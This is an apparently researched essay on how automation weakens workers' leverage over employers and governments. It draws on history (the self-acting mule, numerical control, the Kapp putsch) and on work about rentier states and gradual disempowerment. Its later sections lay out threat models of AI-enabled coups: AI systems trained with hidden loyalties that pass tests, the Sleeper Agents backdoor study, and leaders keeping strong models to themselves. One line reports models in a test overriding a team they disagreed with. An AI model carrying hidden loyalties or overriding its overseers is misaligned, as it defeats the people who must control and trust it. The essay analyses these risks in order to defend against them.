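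The same difficulty arises in American law. Employers may permanently hire other people to replace workers who strike over pay, but it is unclear whether they may replace strikers with machines. OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* proposes that automating a striker's job should be unlawful unless the employer proves a legitimate business reason. But an employer who expected more strikes could truthfully say that the machine would save money.

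The timing of an invention can help show that employers chose a machine to weaken workers, if it followed a strike when wages had not risen. Their choice between two machines that do the same job can also help show this. The best evidence would be a manager who kept his authority even though giving some of it up would have been more profitable.

### A spinning mule without a skilled spinner

A spinning mule turned loose strands of cotton into yarn. A carriage with hundreds of spindles rolled about five feet away from a set of rollers, stretching and twisting the cotton. The spinner then briefly turned the spindles backwards to free the yarn coiled near their tips, and pushed the carriage back while winding the new yarn on. As the yarn built up, he had to keep adjusting the winding speed, because the threads snapped if he wound too fast and tangled if he wound too slowly. By 1800 steam or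 water power could move the carriage outwards, but the rest still took strength and judgement. When the spinners went on strike, most of the mill had to stop.

During a strike near Manchester in 1824, mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that needed no skilled spinner. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles wrote that Roberts refused at first because he knew little about spinning. In 1825 he patented a "self-acting" mule that reversed the spindles, returned the carriage and wound the yarn by itself. In 1830 he patented a pivoting arm that adjusted the speed of winding as the yarn built up. People still had to join broken threads, remove the finished yarn and clean the machine.

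The strike, rather than rising pay, explains why the owners wanted the self-acting mule in 1824. Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, find no rise in spinners' wages before the invention.

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired factories, celebrated the self-acting mule in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). He expected mills to dismiss most of the men and keep adolescents and children. He wrote that the invention proved that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". A review in the Spectator granted that Ure knew the mills well, but doubted that he had the breadth of mind to interpret what he knew. Karl Marx quoted the passage about docility in *Capital* (1867). He agreed with Ure about the machine's purpose, and added that one could write a history of inventions made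 since 1830 to arm employers against workers' revolts.

Both men overestimated what the machine would do. In a 1979 article on the self-acting mule, the economic historian William Lazonick found that the men who minded the new mules kept much of the spinners' old position. A minder ran a pair of mules with two or three younger workers called piecers, who joined broken threads. He recruited the piecers, supervised them, and paid them out of his earnings from the yarn. The minder earned more when the piecers worked harder, so the mill owner got close supervision without paying for overseers. If the owner had replaced the minders with cheaper workers, he would have needed someone else to recruit and supervise the piecers.

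By the late nineteenth century, the minders also had one of the strongest unions in Britain and negotiated printed lists of piece rates with the employers. Lancashire had many competing mills, so an owner who fought his minders during a boom lost orders to his neighbours. The historian Mary Freifeld adds that the machine was never as automatic as its name suggested, because minders still had to adjust it to get good yarn. The owners had wanted the machine to free them from skilled men, but they found it cheaper to keep relying on these workers.

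### Strikes and patents, 1790–1849

Like Roberts's mule, the riveting machine followed a strike. When boilermakers stopped work in 1837, the engineer William Fairbairn "determined to do without them" and developed the machine. But examples like these could mislead, because nobody collects examples of strikes that led to no invention.

Aurich and Dittmar therefore counted more than 500 reports of strikes in *The Times* between 1790 and 1849, and compared them with the number of patents in each of 21 industries. They compared each industry with itself in other years, and adjusted for changes that affected all industries at once. Each extra strike report was associated with 1.8% more patents in the same industry that year. The link was strongest in textiles after 1824, when Parliament legalised trade unions, with each extra report associated with 4.2% more patents, compared with 0.6% in other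 industries.

The new law helps with the comparison because the politicians behind it did not intend to strengthen workers. They expected unions to decline once they were legal, and the prime minister later said he hadn't known what was in the bill. The link between strikes and patents stayed about the same when Aurich and Dittmar allowed for wages and output, so employers were not just responding to high pay or a boom in trade. After 1824, textile patents shifted towards jobs in which workers had not previously organised, and pay in low-wage jobs rose faster. This is what we would expect if employers wanted machines that people less able to strike could operate.

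These results come from a preliminary draft, and newspaper reports are a rough measure of conflict. The results are good evidence that strikes encouraged invention, but not that owners valued control for itself, because, as Aurich and Dittmar point out, employers also learn from a strike that labour may cost more in future.

### Two ways to automate a lathe

Machinists cut metal parts on lathes, milling machines and other machine tools. A machinist reads a drawing, chooses the speed and depth of each cut, and changes them if the tool sounds or feels wrong. After 1945, American engineers developed two ways for a machine tool to make parts without a person guiding it.

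General Electric developed record-playback in 1946–47. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape. The machine could then repeat the movements from the tape to make copies. The company needed less of the machinist's time, but it still needed his skill to record each new part.

In numerical control, a programmer in an office works out the tool's path from a drawing and turns it into a list of numbers, which a controller converts into movements, so a machinist doesn't have to make the first part. The idea came from John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. The US Air Force gave him a contract in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

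Numerical control became the standard method, and record-playback almost disappeared. The historian David Noble thought this had as much to do with power as with engineering. His *Forces of Production* (1984) argues that managers and the Air Force preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from machinists. American industry had just been through the largest wave of strikes in its history, including one at General Electric in 1946. Noble's essay *Social choice in machine design* (1979) quotes a man who had worked on automation at General Electric. The man explained that record-playback left the machinist in control of the speed of work, whereas numerical control gave that control to managers, who he thought should have it.

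Noble also argues that lower costs do not explain why numerical control prevailed. The military spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959, and the Air Force bought more than 100 of the machines for its contractors. Few small firms could have afforded them. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984), he cited a study of metalworking which found that machinists and other direct labour made up about 10% of production costs, but engineers directed 80% of their cost-cutting efforts at them.

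That comparison is weaker than it looks. A machinist who takes an hour to make a part also occupies an expensive machine for that hour, so a faster method saves machine time as well as wages. The man from General Electric gives better evidence, since he names control as the advantage. But he could have wanted control to get more parts out of each machine.

### The engineers' explanation

Noble's critics point to what aircraft makers needed. *Vault // 1958*, an article from the time by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, explains that supersonic aircraft and missiles had to be both strong and light, so manufacturers wanted to cut whole sections from solid metal instead of riveting smaller pieces together. A machinist could not easily guide a tool by hand along the complicated curves of these sections, and record-playback could only repeat what a machinist had done. With numerical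 control, an engineer could also correct one line of the program without making the whole part again.

For these parts, the technical explanation is convincing. The Air Force wanted accurately made aircraft and could pay whatever they cost, so it had reason to prefer numerical control even if it had no quarrel with machinists. Noble's argument is stronger for simpler parts, which machinists could already make well. He accepts that record-playback had technical shortcomings at first, but says nobody spent enough money or time to find out whether engineers could overcome them. Without that trial, we can't tell how much the desire to control workers influenced the choice.

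Critics also doubted that numerical control took skill away from machinists. James Fallows reviewed Noble's book and later discussed this in the *New York Review of Books* with Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool company in Michigan. Kuttner agreed that large aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting metal, but said these firms owned fewer than 10% of the machines. Most were in small workshops that made parts to order, where he thought numerical control had made the work more skilled. Fallows admired Noble's history of the machines, but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills people. Noble's account of why the Air Force and large firms chose the technology could still be right even if small firms later used it differently.

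### The machines at Lynn

Noble studied how the machines were used at General Electric's factory in Lynn, Massachusetts. Managers there expected numerical control to turn machinists into button-pushers, and disputed with the union over how much the new job should pay. But programs contained mistakes, metal varied in hardness, and tools wore out, so somebody had to watch each cut and step in before the machine ruined an expensive part. An operator who resented his pay could do exactly what the program required and let the machine produce scrap.

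In 1968 the company started the Pilot Program, in which a group of operators worked without a foreman, did some of the planning, and received a bonus. The company ended the programme in 1975. Noble thinks it worked well enough to continue, and that managers stopped it because it threatened their authority.

If he is right, this is stronger evidence than the choice of machine that managers valued control more than profit. But the bonus cost money, and other workers in the factory could have demanded the same terms. Managers might have ended a successful experiment because they couldn't afford to repeat it everywhere. They might also have feared that workers who could run the shop by themselves would ask for more later, which is also a worry about cost.

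The mule and numerical control both fell short of what employers had hoped for. Each did most of the physical work but still needed somebody to deal with what went wrong, and that person kept some leverage.

### What bosses do

Harry Braverman made deskilling the centre of a general theory in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers separate the planning of work from the doing of it, so that managers hold the knowledge and workers follow instructions. Numerical control was one of his examples.

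Braverman also took an argument about cost from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. If one person makes a whole product, the employer has to pay for the skill that the hardest step requires, even during the easy steps. Suppose skilled workers earn £2 a day, unskilled workers earn £1, and only a quarter of the work takes skill. Eight skilled workers cost £16 a day, while two skilled and six unskilled workers cost £10 for the same work. The employer can also replace most of the second group easily, and so gains more control even if the only aim was to save money.

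In *What Do Bosses Do*, the economist Stephen Marglin (1974) asked whether technology shapes the organisation of work or the other way round, and argued that employers' desire for control came first. Adam Smith had praised a pin workshop in which each man did one or two steps. Marglin replied that a single worker could save almost as much time by drawing wire for several days, then cutting it, then sharpening it. In his view, employers gave each worker one step because a worker who made only pinheads could not sell them and needed the employer to put the pieces together. He also argued that early factories succeeded, before machines gave them much of an advantage, mainly because owners could watch people and make them work longer.

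In a 1986 reply, "What Do Bosses Really Do?", the historian David Landes argued that dividing up the work did make pins cheaper, for the reason Babbage gave. He said that workshops full of hand workers had seldom done better than people working at home, and that factories took over when they had powered machines. He added that if employers had contributed only discipline, workers could have formed their own workshops and sold the same goods for less.

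Landes's last argument is strong where workers could borrow money to buy machines, but few could. A group of spinners might have run a mill as well as its owner and still been unable to buy one. Even so, Marglin needs cases where employers chose a more expensive method because it gave them control. Employers may want control so they can make people work longer for the same pay, but that also saves them money.

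### Strong unions, strikes and robots

Modern data can show whether firms automate more when workers are better able to resist them. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, starts from a bargaining problem. A firm pays for machinery before it agrees wages, and loses part of that money if the workers walk out. In slightly simplified form, the wage is

$$w = \beta\,[\,Y - K(1-\sigma)\,].$$

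Here $Y$ is the value of what the worker produces, $K$ is the cost of the machinery, $\sigma$ is the share of that cost the firm can't recover if work stops, and $\beta$ is the worker's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Suppose $Y$ is 100, $K$ is 60 and $\beta$ is 1/2.

| Share of machinery cost lost in a stoppage | Wage | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 35 | 5 |
| All | 50 | −10 |

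In the last row, the firm would have done better not to buy the machinery. It could instead buy robots, which don't bargain. If workers had less bargaining power, say 1/4, the wage in the last row would be 25 and the firm would make a profit of 15, so it would have less reason to replace the workers.

Presidente tests this with data on industrial robots in 53 countries from 1993 to 2013. Countries with stronger unions and legal protection for workers adopted more robots per worker, especially in industries such as car making, where firms can't easily resell their equipment. In an earlier draft, Presidente estimated that a constitutional right to form unions accounts for 20–50% of the variation in robots per worker, after allowing for income, education and population.

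Japan is one exception to the pattern. Its car industry had about 100 robots per thousand employees, as many as Belgium's or France's, although union agreements cover well under 20% of Japanese workers. Presidente warns that his results aren't necessarily causal, because countries differ in many ways and his data cover whole industries, not individual firms.

The evidence on strikes is less clear. *The robots strike back* (2026), which covers 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017, finds no conclusive evidence that strikes by themselves lead to more robots. Strikes were associated with more automation where the law leaves employers and workers largely to themselves, and with slower automation in countries with more regulation and cooperation. A German study, *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (2025), finds that when factories bring in robots, existing workers are less likely to leave or lose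 their jobs if they have an elected works council. Firms with strong worker representation may therefore buy robots without using them to get rid of workers.

Unions can also discourage innovation. *Do Unions Affect Innovation* compares American firms where a union narrowly won a workplace election with firms where it narrowly lost. Since a few votes decided the result, the two groups should otherwise be similar. Three years later, firms where the union won had 8.7% fewer patents. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of countries, but the study counts patents of every kind and doesn't show whether those firms automated more or less.

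The modern studies make it plausible that employers automate partly to escape workers' bargaining power, at least where labour relations are hostile. None measures whether employers also want control for reasons other than money. Presidente's model assumes that firms want only profit, and it still predicts more robots where workers have more bargaining power.

### From the workplace to the country

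In August 1949, while the Air Force was beginning to pay for numerical control, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, to warn him about automation (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949). Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and a large company had asked him whether to develop automatic controls. He told Reuther he would have advised the company that it could connect a cheap computer to instruments that took readings and motors that moved machinery, and let the computer monitor its own results. He thought this would lead to car assembly lines without workers.

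Wiener had refused to help the company, but expected it to get the same advice elsewhere. He predicted an unemployment crisis within 10 to 20 years, or within two if a war took workers into the armed forces. He offered to support Reuther if the union made the machines itself and used the profits to benefit workers, or if it preferred to suppress the idea. The two men corresponded until 1952. Wiener was wrong about the timing. The Korean War began in 1950, but American unemployment stayed below 7% every year up to 1969.

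Wiener feared that people who competed with machines would have to accept the conditions of slaves, whatever the machines' owners intended. He didn't accuse the company of wanting power over anyone. His fear made him care who owned the machines, and he told Reuther that he knew of no industrial group both honest enough to trust with the technology and strong enough to keep it.

Even employers who want control usually want it for a narrow purpose, so a wish to control people at work is weak evidence of a wish to control them everywhere. A manager who moves programming to an office can decide how fast a lathe cuts, but he doesn't need to decide how the machinist votes. The machinist can resign, and the law limits what the manager may tell her to do. If a machine replaces her completely, he no longer has any reason to direct her work.

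These cases show that people in charge will sometimes spend money to depend less on others. Under the decision rule, depending less on others weakens a deterrent to takeover, because those in charge would lose less labour by seizing control. But the mill owners' wish to be free of the spinners is very weak evidence about whether they would have wanted to control the country even if everyone had kept working.

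An owner can also gain political influence from automation without trying to. In a study of 15 western European countries, Anelli finds that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved to industries with fewer union members. *Unions and robots* finds that between 2004 and 2014, one more robot per thousand workers in an American congressional district made its representative about two percentage points less likely to vote as unions wanted. If owners can weaken their opponents by lawfully buying machines, they gain more from keeping to the existing rules and have less reason to seize power.

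## Governments that no longer depend on workers

A government can come to need people less, just as an employer can. It now taxes their wages and hires them as soldiers, police officers, clerks and judges. If AI systems generated the revenue and did these jobs, ministers would have less reason to look after citizens, even if no minister wanted more power.

### Serving people because the state needs them

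People influence a government when they vote, protest or strike, but also without trying, because it depends on them to run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

Suppose, for example, that a government spends 100 on a girl's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by 400, and it taxes earnings at 30%. It gets back 120, so it gains 20 even if no minister cares about her. If competition from machines cuts the increase in her earnings to 200, the government gets back 60 and loses 40. It will then pay for her education only if it has another reason to, such as wanting her parents' votes.

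Drago and Laine (2025) make much the same argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They accept that most parents will still want human teachers, but say this won't keep schools open unless somebody with money has a reason to fund them. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine expect governments to rely much more on these taxes, and less on taxing wages, as AI companies grow and people lose their jobs.

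A government also has to keep its police and soldiers loyal. If it treats them or their families too badly, they may refuse orders, overthrow it, or stand aside while somebody else does. Armed machines would be less likely to refuse, and AI surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it started. Clerks and judges can make allowances when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, people might no longer understand the rules they lived under.

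Governments could stop depending on workers without anyone planning it. A finance ministry might automate its tax office to save money, and a defence ministry might automate its army because a rival country had done so. Elections could continue while ministers increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, which they distinguish from a takeover.

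The argument relies on governments treating people well because they need them, but governments sometimes mistreat people they need. The Russian state, for example, needed its peasants and made them serfs. Being needed protects people when they can withhold their work, or when they work better if they are educated and willing. Citizens for whom neither is true would lose less protection if machines replaced them.

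### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their income from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on rents, such as payments from foreigners for oil. Pumping oil takes few workers, and the money can go straight to the government. According to rentier-state theory, a ruler with this income can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force. People who pay little tax may also be less inclined to demand a say in how the government spends its money.

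Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and compared the score with the country's fuel exports five years earlier, as a share of its economy. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been before. He estimated that oil lowered the scores of countries as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points.

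Oil seemed to do the most harm in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 would lose 0.93 points if it began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. With an average income of $8,000, it would lose only 0.16 points. Exports of food and other crops did not have this effect. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private owners.

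The evidence about taxes is weaker. Countries that got more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and goods were more democratic a year later, but the link faded within two or three years. Accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. If that is right, most of oil's effect did not come from replacing taxes.

Ross's main method also doesn't rule out other explanations, because countries with oil may differ from the rest in ways he didn't measure, such as how colonial powers drew their borders. He reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times.

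Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made comparisons of this kind in 2011, using data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil or other minerals kept countries from becoming democratic. They argued that earlier studies had missed differences between countries and may have confused cause and effect. A dictatorship might, for example, drive away other businesses and so end up relying on oil. They also examined 53 countries that depended on natural resources, and judged that the resources might have held back democracy in only eight of them.

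In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They point out that no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year before 1918, so most of the two centuries of data are of little use for studying oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms.

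Andersen and Ross allowed for a change in oil's effect around 1980 and found that oil had strongly hindered democracy since then. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Most of the 53 countries that Haber and Menaldo examined had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

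The timing supports rentier-state theory, since oil can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if he gets the money. Likewise, a government could do without taxes on wages only if it owned profitable AI systems or could tax the companies that did.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil has a general effect on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny states that appear in the data only because they survived. The effect disappears when Smith and Waldner correct for this. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while they were major oil producers.

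Oil income has probably helped some dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Oil states are only a partial test of the argument about AI, because their rulers may not need much tax but still need soldiers, officials and oil workers. AI that replaced these people too could have a much larger effect, as Drago and Laine expect, but evidence from oil states can't show whether it would.

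### What Norway had before it found oil

Norway's fuel exports were worth 13.5% of its economy in 1995, not far below Syria's 15%, according to Ross. Norway remained a democracy, and its government invests the oil money in a national fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen.

The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, is cautious about whether other countries could copy this. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

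Norway's success shows that good institutions can survive a large income from oil, so countries that want to keep their democracy would do better to strengthen their institutions before AI replaces most workers than afterwards. But Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. It still needs taxpayers, and Norwegians still staff its army and civil service. Its example therefore doesn't show that good institutions could survive if the government needed nobody's work.

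### Why rulers shared the vote

Historians and economists have explained the spread of the vote in several ways, not all of which depend on rulers needing people's work. If rulers let people vote mainly because they needed their work, voting rights might be less secure once machines did that work.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but nobody could trust them to keep paying once the danger had passed. Suppose poor people could gain 5 a year from a revolution, but are organised enough to attempt one in only one year out of five. If the rich pay them 10 in that year and nothing in the others, the poor average 2 a year and would do better to revolt. If the poor win the vote and use it to tax the rich by 6 every year, they have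 no reason to revolt.

There is good evidence for this explanation. Revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 led to democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Aidt and Franck found that places in England near the Swing riots of 1830 were more likely to elect supporters of reform the following year. Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a study of the history of voting rights across the world, concluded that elites gave poorer men the vote in response to threats of revolution.

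People who had lost their jobs to machines could still revolt, and might have more reason to. They would be more likely to succeed if soldiers were unwilling to shoot them, so replacing soldiers and police with machines would weaken the threat of revolution more than replacing factory workers would.

Governments may also have given men the vote because they needed them to fight. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues find in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote, but only during wars. Governments might have wanted to reward conscripts for their service, or feared so many armed men. Neither reason would apply if machines did the fighting.

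Competition between political parties depends much less on whether people work. A party may give a group the vote because it expects the group's support. *Women & the Vote* (Teele, 2020) finds that women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it, in 44% of the countries that gave it to them. In these countries, politicians tended to support reform if they faced serious competition and thought women would vote for them. Przeworski also thinks electoral calculation, rather than fear of revolution, explains most extensions of the vote to women. A politician who wants people's votes has little reason to care whether they have jobs, but this helps those people only where elections already decide who governs.

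These theories explain why people got the vote, and keeping it may be easier than winning it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the vote prevents a revolution only if the rich can't easily take it back once the poor are no longer a threat. Displacing workers would therefore not cancel anyone's right to vote. But a government that wanted to abolish elections would have less reason to fear strikes or a mutiny if machines had replaced workers and soldiers.

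### How many workers AI has replaced so far

Governments still depend heavily on workers, whose pay makes up more than half of the American economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that AI had not caused widespread displacement, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. A firm can use AI without replacing any workers. These figures can show that displacement has begun in some jobs, but they are little help in predicting what a government would do if most people had no wages to tax.

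Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If a rich democracy came to get a similar share from AI companies, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that its government no longer needed most of its people.

### What people could still use

People without jobs could still vote. Pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A commenter on the online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* doubts that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive a large share of income. The commenter expects a democracy where labour had no value to be much more stable than past monarchies or dictatorships.

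The essay's reply is that present institutions rest on people needing one another, and might last for a while out of habit after that need ended. Pensioners are also a somewhat different case, because most working people expect to retire and want pensions to be there when they do. If nearly everyone were out of work, voters might still agree on what they wanted, but the people who ran the machines would not expect to need it.

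The commenter concedes that the need for human soldiers is an important check on governments today, and says countries would need stronger formal checks to replace it. For example, the law could require a court's approval before anyone used armed machines against citizens. This would help only if the machines obeyed the court and nobody could secretly change whose orders they followed.

People could also vote to tax the income from AI, which could in principle leave them richer than their wages did. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on them. An official who can stop a family's only income has great power over how that family behaves. Drago and Laine add that governments might keep taxes on AI low for fear of falling behind other countries.

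Owning shares or land would give people an income that didn't come from the government, but they would still need a government willing to protect their property through its courts and police. The commenter notes that this applies to the owners of AI companies too. A government with a loyal army of machines could easily tax even a billionaire.

Consumers buy about 70% of what the American economy produces, but their spending would give them less influence than that share suggests. A company would not gain from customers whose money came from its own taxes. Suppose the government taxes a company 100 and gives the money to people who spend it all on the company's products. If the products cost 60 to make, the company gets its 100 back but is 60 worse off than if it had paid no tax. Its owners would do better to keep the 100 and use their machines to make things for themselves. The essay describes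 a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, trade among themselves, and leave everyone else to manage alone.

Strikes would stop working if nobody needed the strikers' labour, but workers would not all lose this power at once. While power station crews, soldiers and technicians are still needed, they could refuse to work unless the government gave everyone a share of the income from AI. They would have to do this before machines replaced them, and would probably have to win something more lasting than a promise of payments.

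Rulers might also still fear revolt. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, think threats of revolt explain why some oil-rich rulers share their wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman built up public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small group around the president kept the money, and most people stayed very poor.

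Oman shows that a ruler can have reason to look after people even if he hardly needs their taxes. But Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last. A government that bought off its opponents could return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones would make rebellion much harder. Their argument is strongest where machines have replaced soldiers as well as workers. Until then, a ruler who abandoned millions of unemployed people would have to trust soldiers whose relatives were among them.

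### Having less to lose

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that needs its citizens less doesn't necessarily want more control over them. It might neglect them instead. For example, it could close schools to save money, without arresting anyone or cancelling an election.

Under the decision rule, a government that no longer depends on workers has lost a deterrent but has no new motive. A president who has lost an election might want to stay in office illegally, but leave because strikes and unpaid taxes would make power worth too little. If machines did the work and brought in the money, she might stay. A president who would rather leave than rule illegally, even if everyone kept working, would still leave.

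AI could also give people more reason to seek control of a government by making that control more valuable. A ruler who could spend the income from a country's AI systems as he liked would have more to gain from holding office than one who had to persuade millions of people to pay taxes. Ross cites research finding that countries rich in natural resources are more likely to have civil wars, perhaps partly because control of them is worth more. This motive would come from the concentration of income, so a country could reduce it by spreading ownership widely, even if machines did all the work.

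## Developers who could replace the staff a seizure of power needs

Someone who wants to seize a government needs soldiers to hold its buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the electricity running. Any of these people can refuse, and in Berlin in 1920 enough of them did to defeat a coup within a week. AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work for whoever controls it, and the companies that develop AI are well placed to use it this way.

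### The Kapp putsch

After the First World War, the Allies pressed the new German republic to disband the Free Corps, armed units made up largely of former soldiers. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent a Free Corps brigade into Berlin on 13 March 1920, and his ally Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. The defence minister, Gustav Noske, wanted to fight, but almost all his generals advised against it. The ministers fled, and some of them called a general strike.

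In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) recalls being an official in the chancellery on the morning of the putsch. He hid the chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how bare the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp. A man with two armed soldiers asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution and recognised only the lawful chancellor, then walked out with the stamps.

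The central bank refused to pay the plotters, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources. By 15 March, strikers had stopped Berlin's traffic, electricity, gas and water, and two days later Kapp gave up. Brecht attributes the failure equally to the workers, the loyalty of senior officials and the shallowness of the plot. He was one of those officials and may overrate their part, since many officials in the eastern provinces went along with Kapp.

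Refusal by soldiers or officials doesn't always protect an elected government. The soldiers who would not fire on Lüttwitz's brigade left the ministers defenceless, and machines that obeyed the constitution might have stopped the brigade outside the city. Refusal also depends on officials recognising that an order is unlawful. Brecht points out that officials were in a different position twelve years later, under Papen and Hitler, because the constitutional president had appointed the new chancellor.

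### Machines in place of conspirators

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Davidson also discusses the argument in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already described AI that helps a small group gain power over everyone else as a more likely threat than a war between AI and humanity.

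The most open method is to staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey one person. A general who plans a coup today has to sound out his officers, any of whom may report him. He would not need to persuade anyone if he commanded machines that obeyed only him. This method mainly helps people who already lead an institution, such as a general or a president, and the developer might only supply the systems.

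A developer's leaders could also train AI systems with hidden loyalties, so that the systems behaved normally in tests but later obeyed the leaders instead of the customer. Armies and ministries would then install these systems without knowing whom they would obey. At present, many researchers would have to help or fail to notice. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models already produced most of the code at major AI companies. If AI systems came to train their successors, each generation could pass on the loyalty with hardly anyone involved.

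Nobody is known to have built such a system for a coup, but researchers have hidden simpler behaviour in models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because recognising a date is far easier than secretly serving someone's interests for years.

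Leaders of a developer could also keep its strongest systems to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's next system, which they gradually turn to their own ends. Davidson and colleagues think such a group could gain a decisive lead in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These systems would replace the advisers and specialists that a plot needs. People would still have to hold buildings and run power stations, so exclusive access would be more dangerous once machines could do that work too.

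### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers write and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, have their systems audited for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These safeguards have to be ready before AI can substantially help with a coup, because whoever carried one out could then block them.

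Using several suppliers helps only if a plotter would need most of their systems. Suppose an army has three suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least two have done so is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single supplier, but the chance that at least one has is 27%. If one supplier's machines could seize the capital while the others stood idle, the army would have been safer with one supplier. To benefit from having three, it would need to give the other machines the ability and the instructions to resist.

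A rule against coups could also give machines something like the power to refuse that Brecht described. Anthropic tells its Claude models, in the document that sets out how they should behave, not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The rule is valuable if the models follow it under pressure, but the people it is meant to restrain can rewrite the document or train a version of Claude without the rule. Outsiders would therefore have to check which version the company's leaders were using. A machine that judges its orders can also judge wrongly, as models did in Lynch and colleagues' test when they overrode a team they disagreed with.

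### What could move a developer

Hidden loyalties raise $p$, the chance of success, and machines that can do the staff's work reduce $L$, the labour that a coup's leaders would lose. Neither explains why a rich executive would prefer a coup to running the company.

The table uses invented numbers to apply the decision rule to the people who run a developer. It assumes that machines already do all the work, so a successful takeover is worth the full value of control, $G$. It also assumes that a failed takeover is worth nothing.

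| Situation | Control ($G$) | Carrying on ($C$) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawful business | 50 | 60 | no chance is enough |
| Business and control are both worth ten times as much | 500 | 600 | no chance is enough |
| There is an even chance that a rival seizes power | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| The leaders are sure that they would govern well | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
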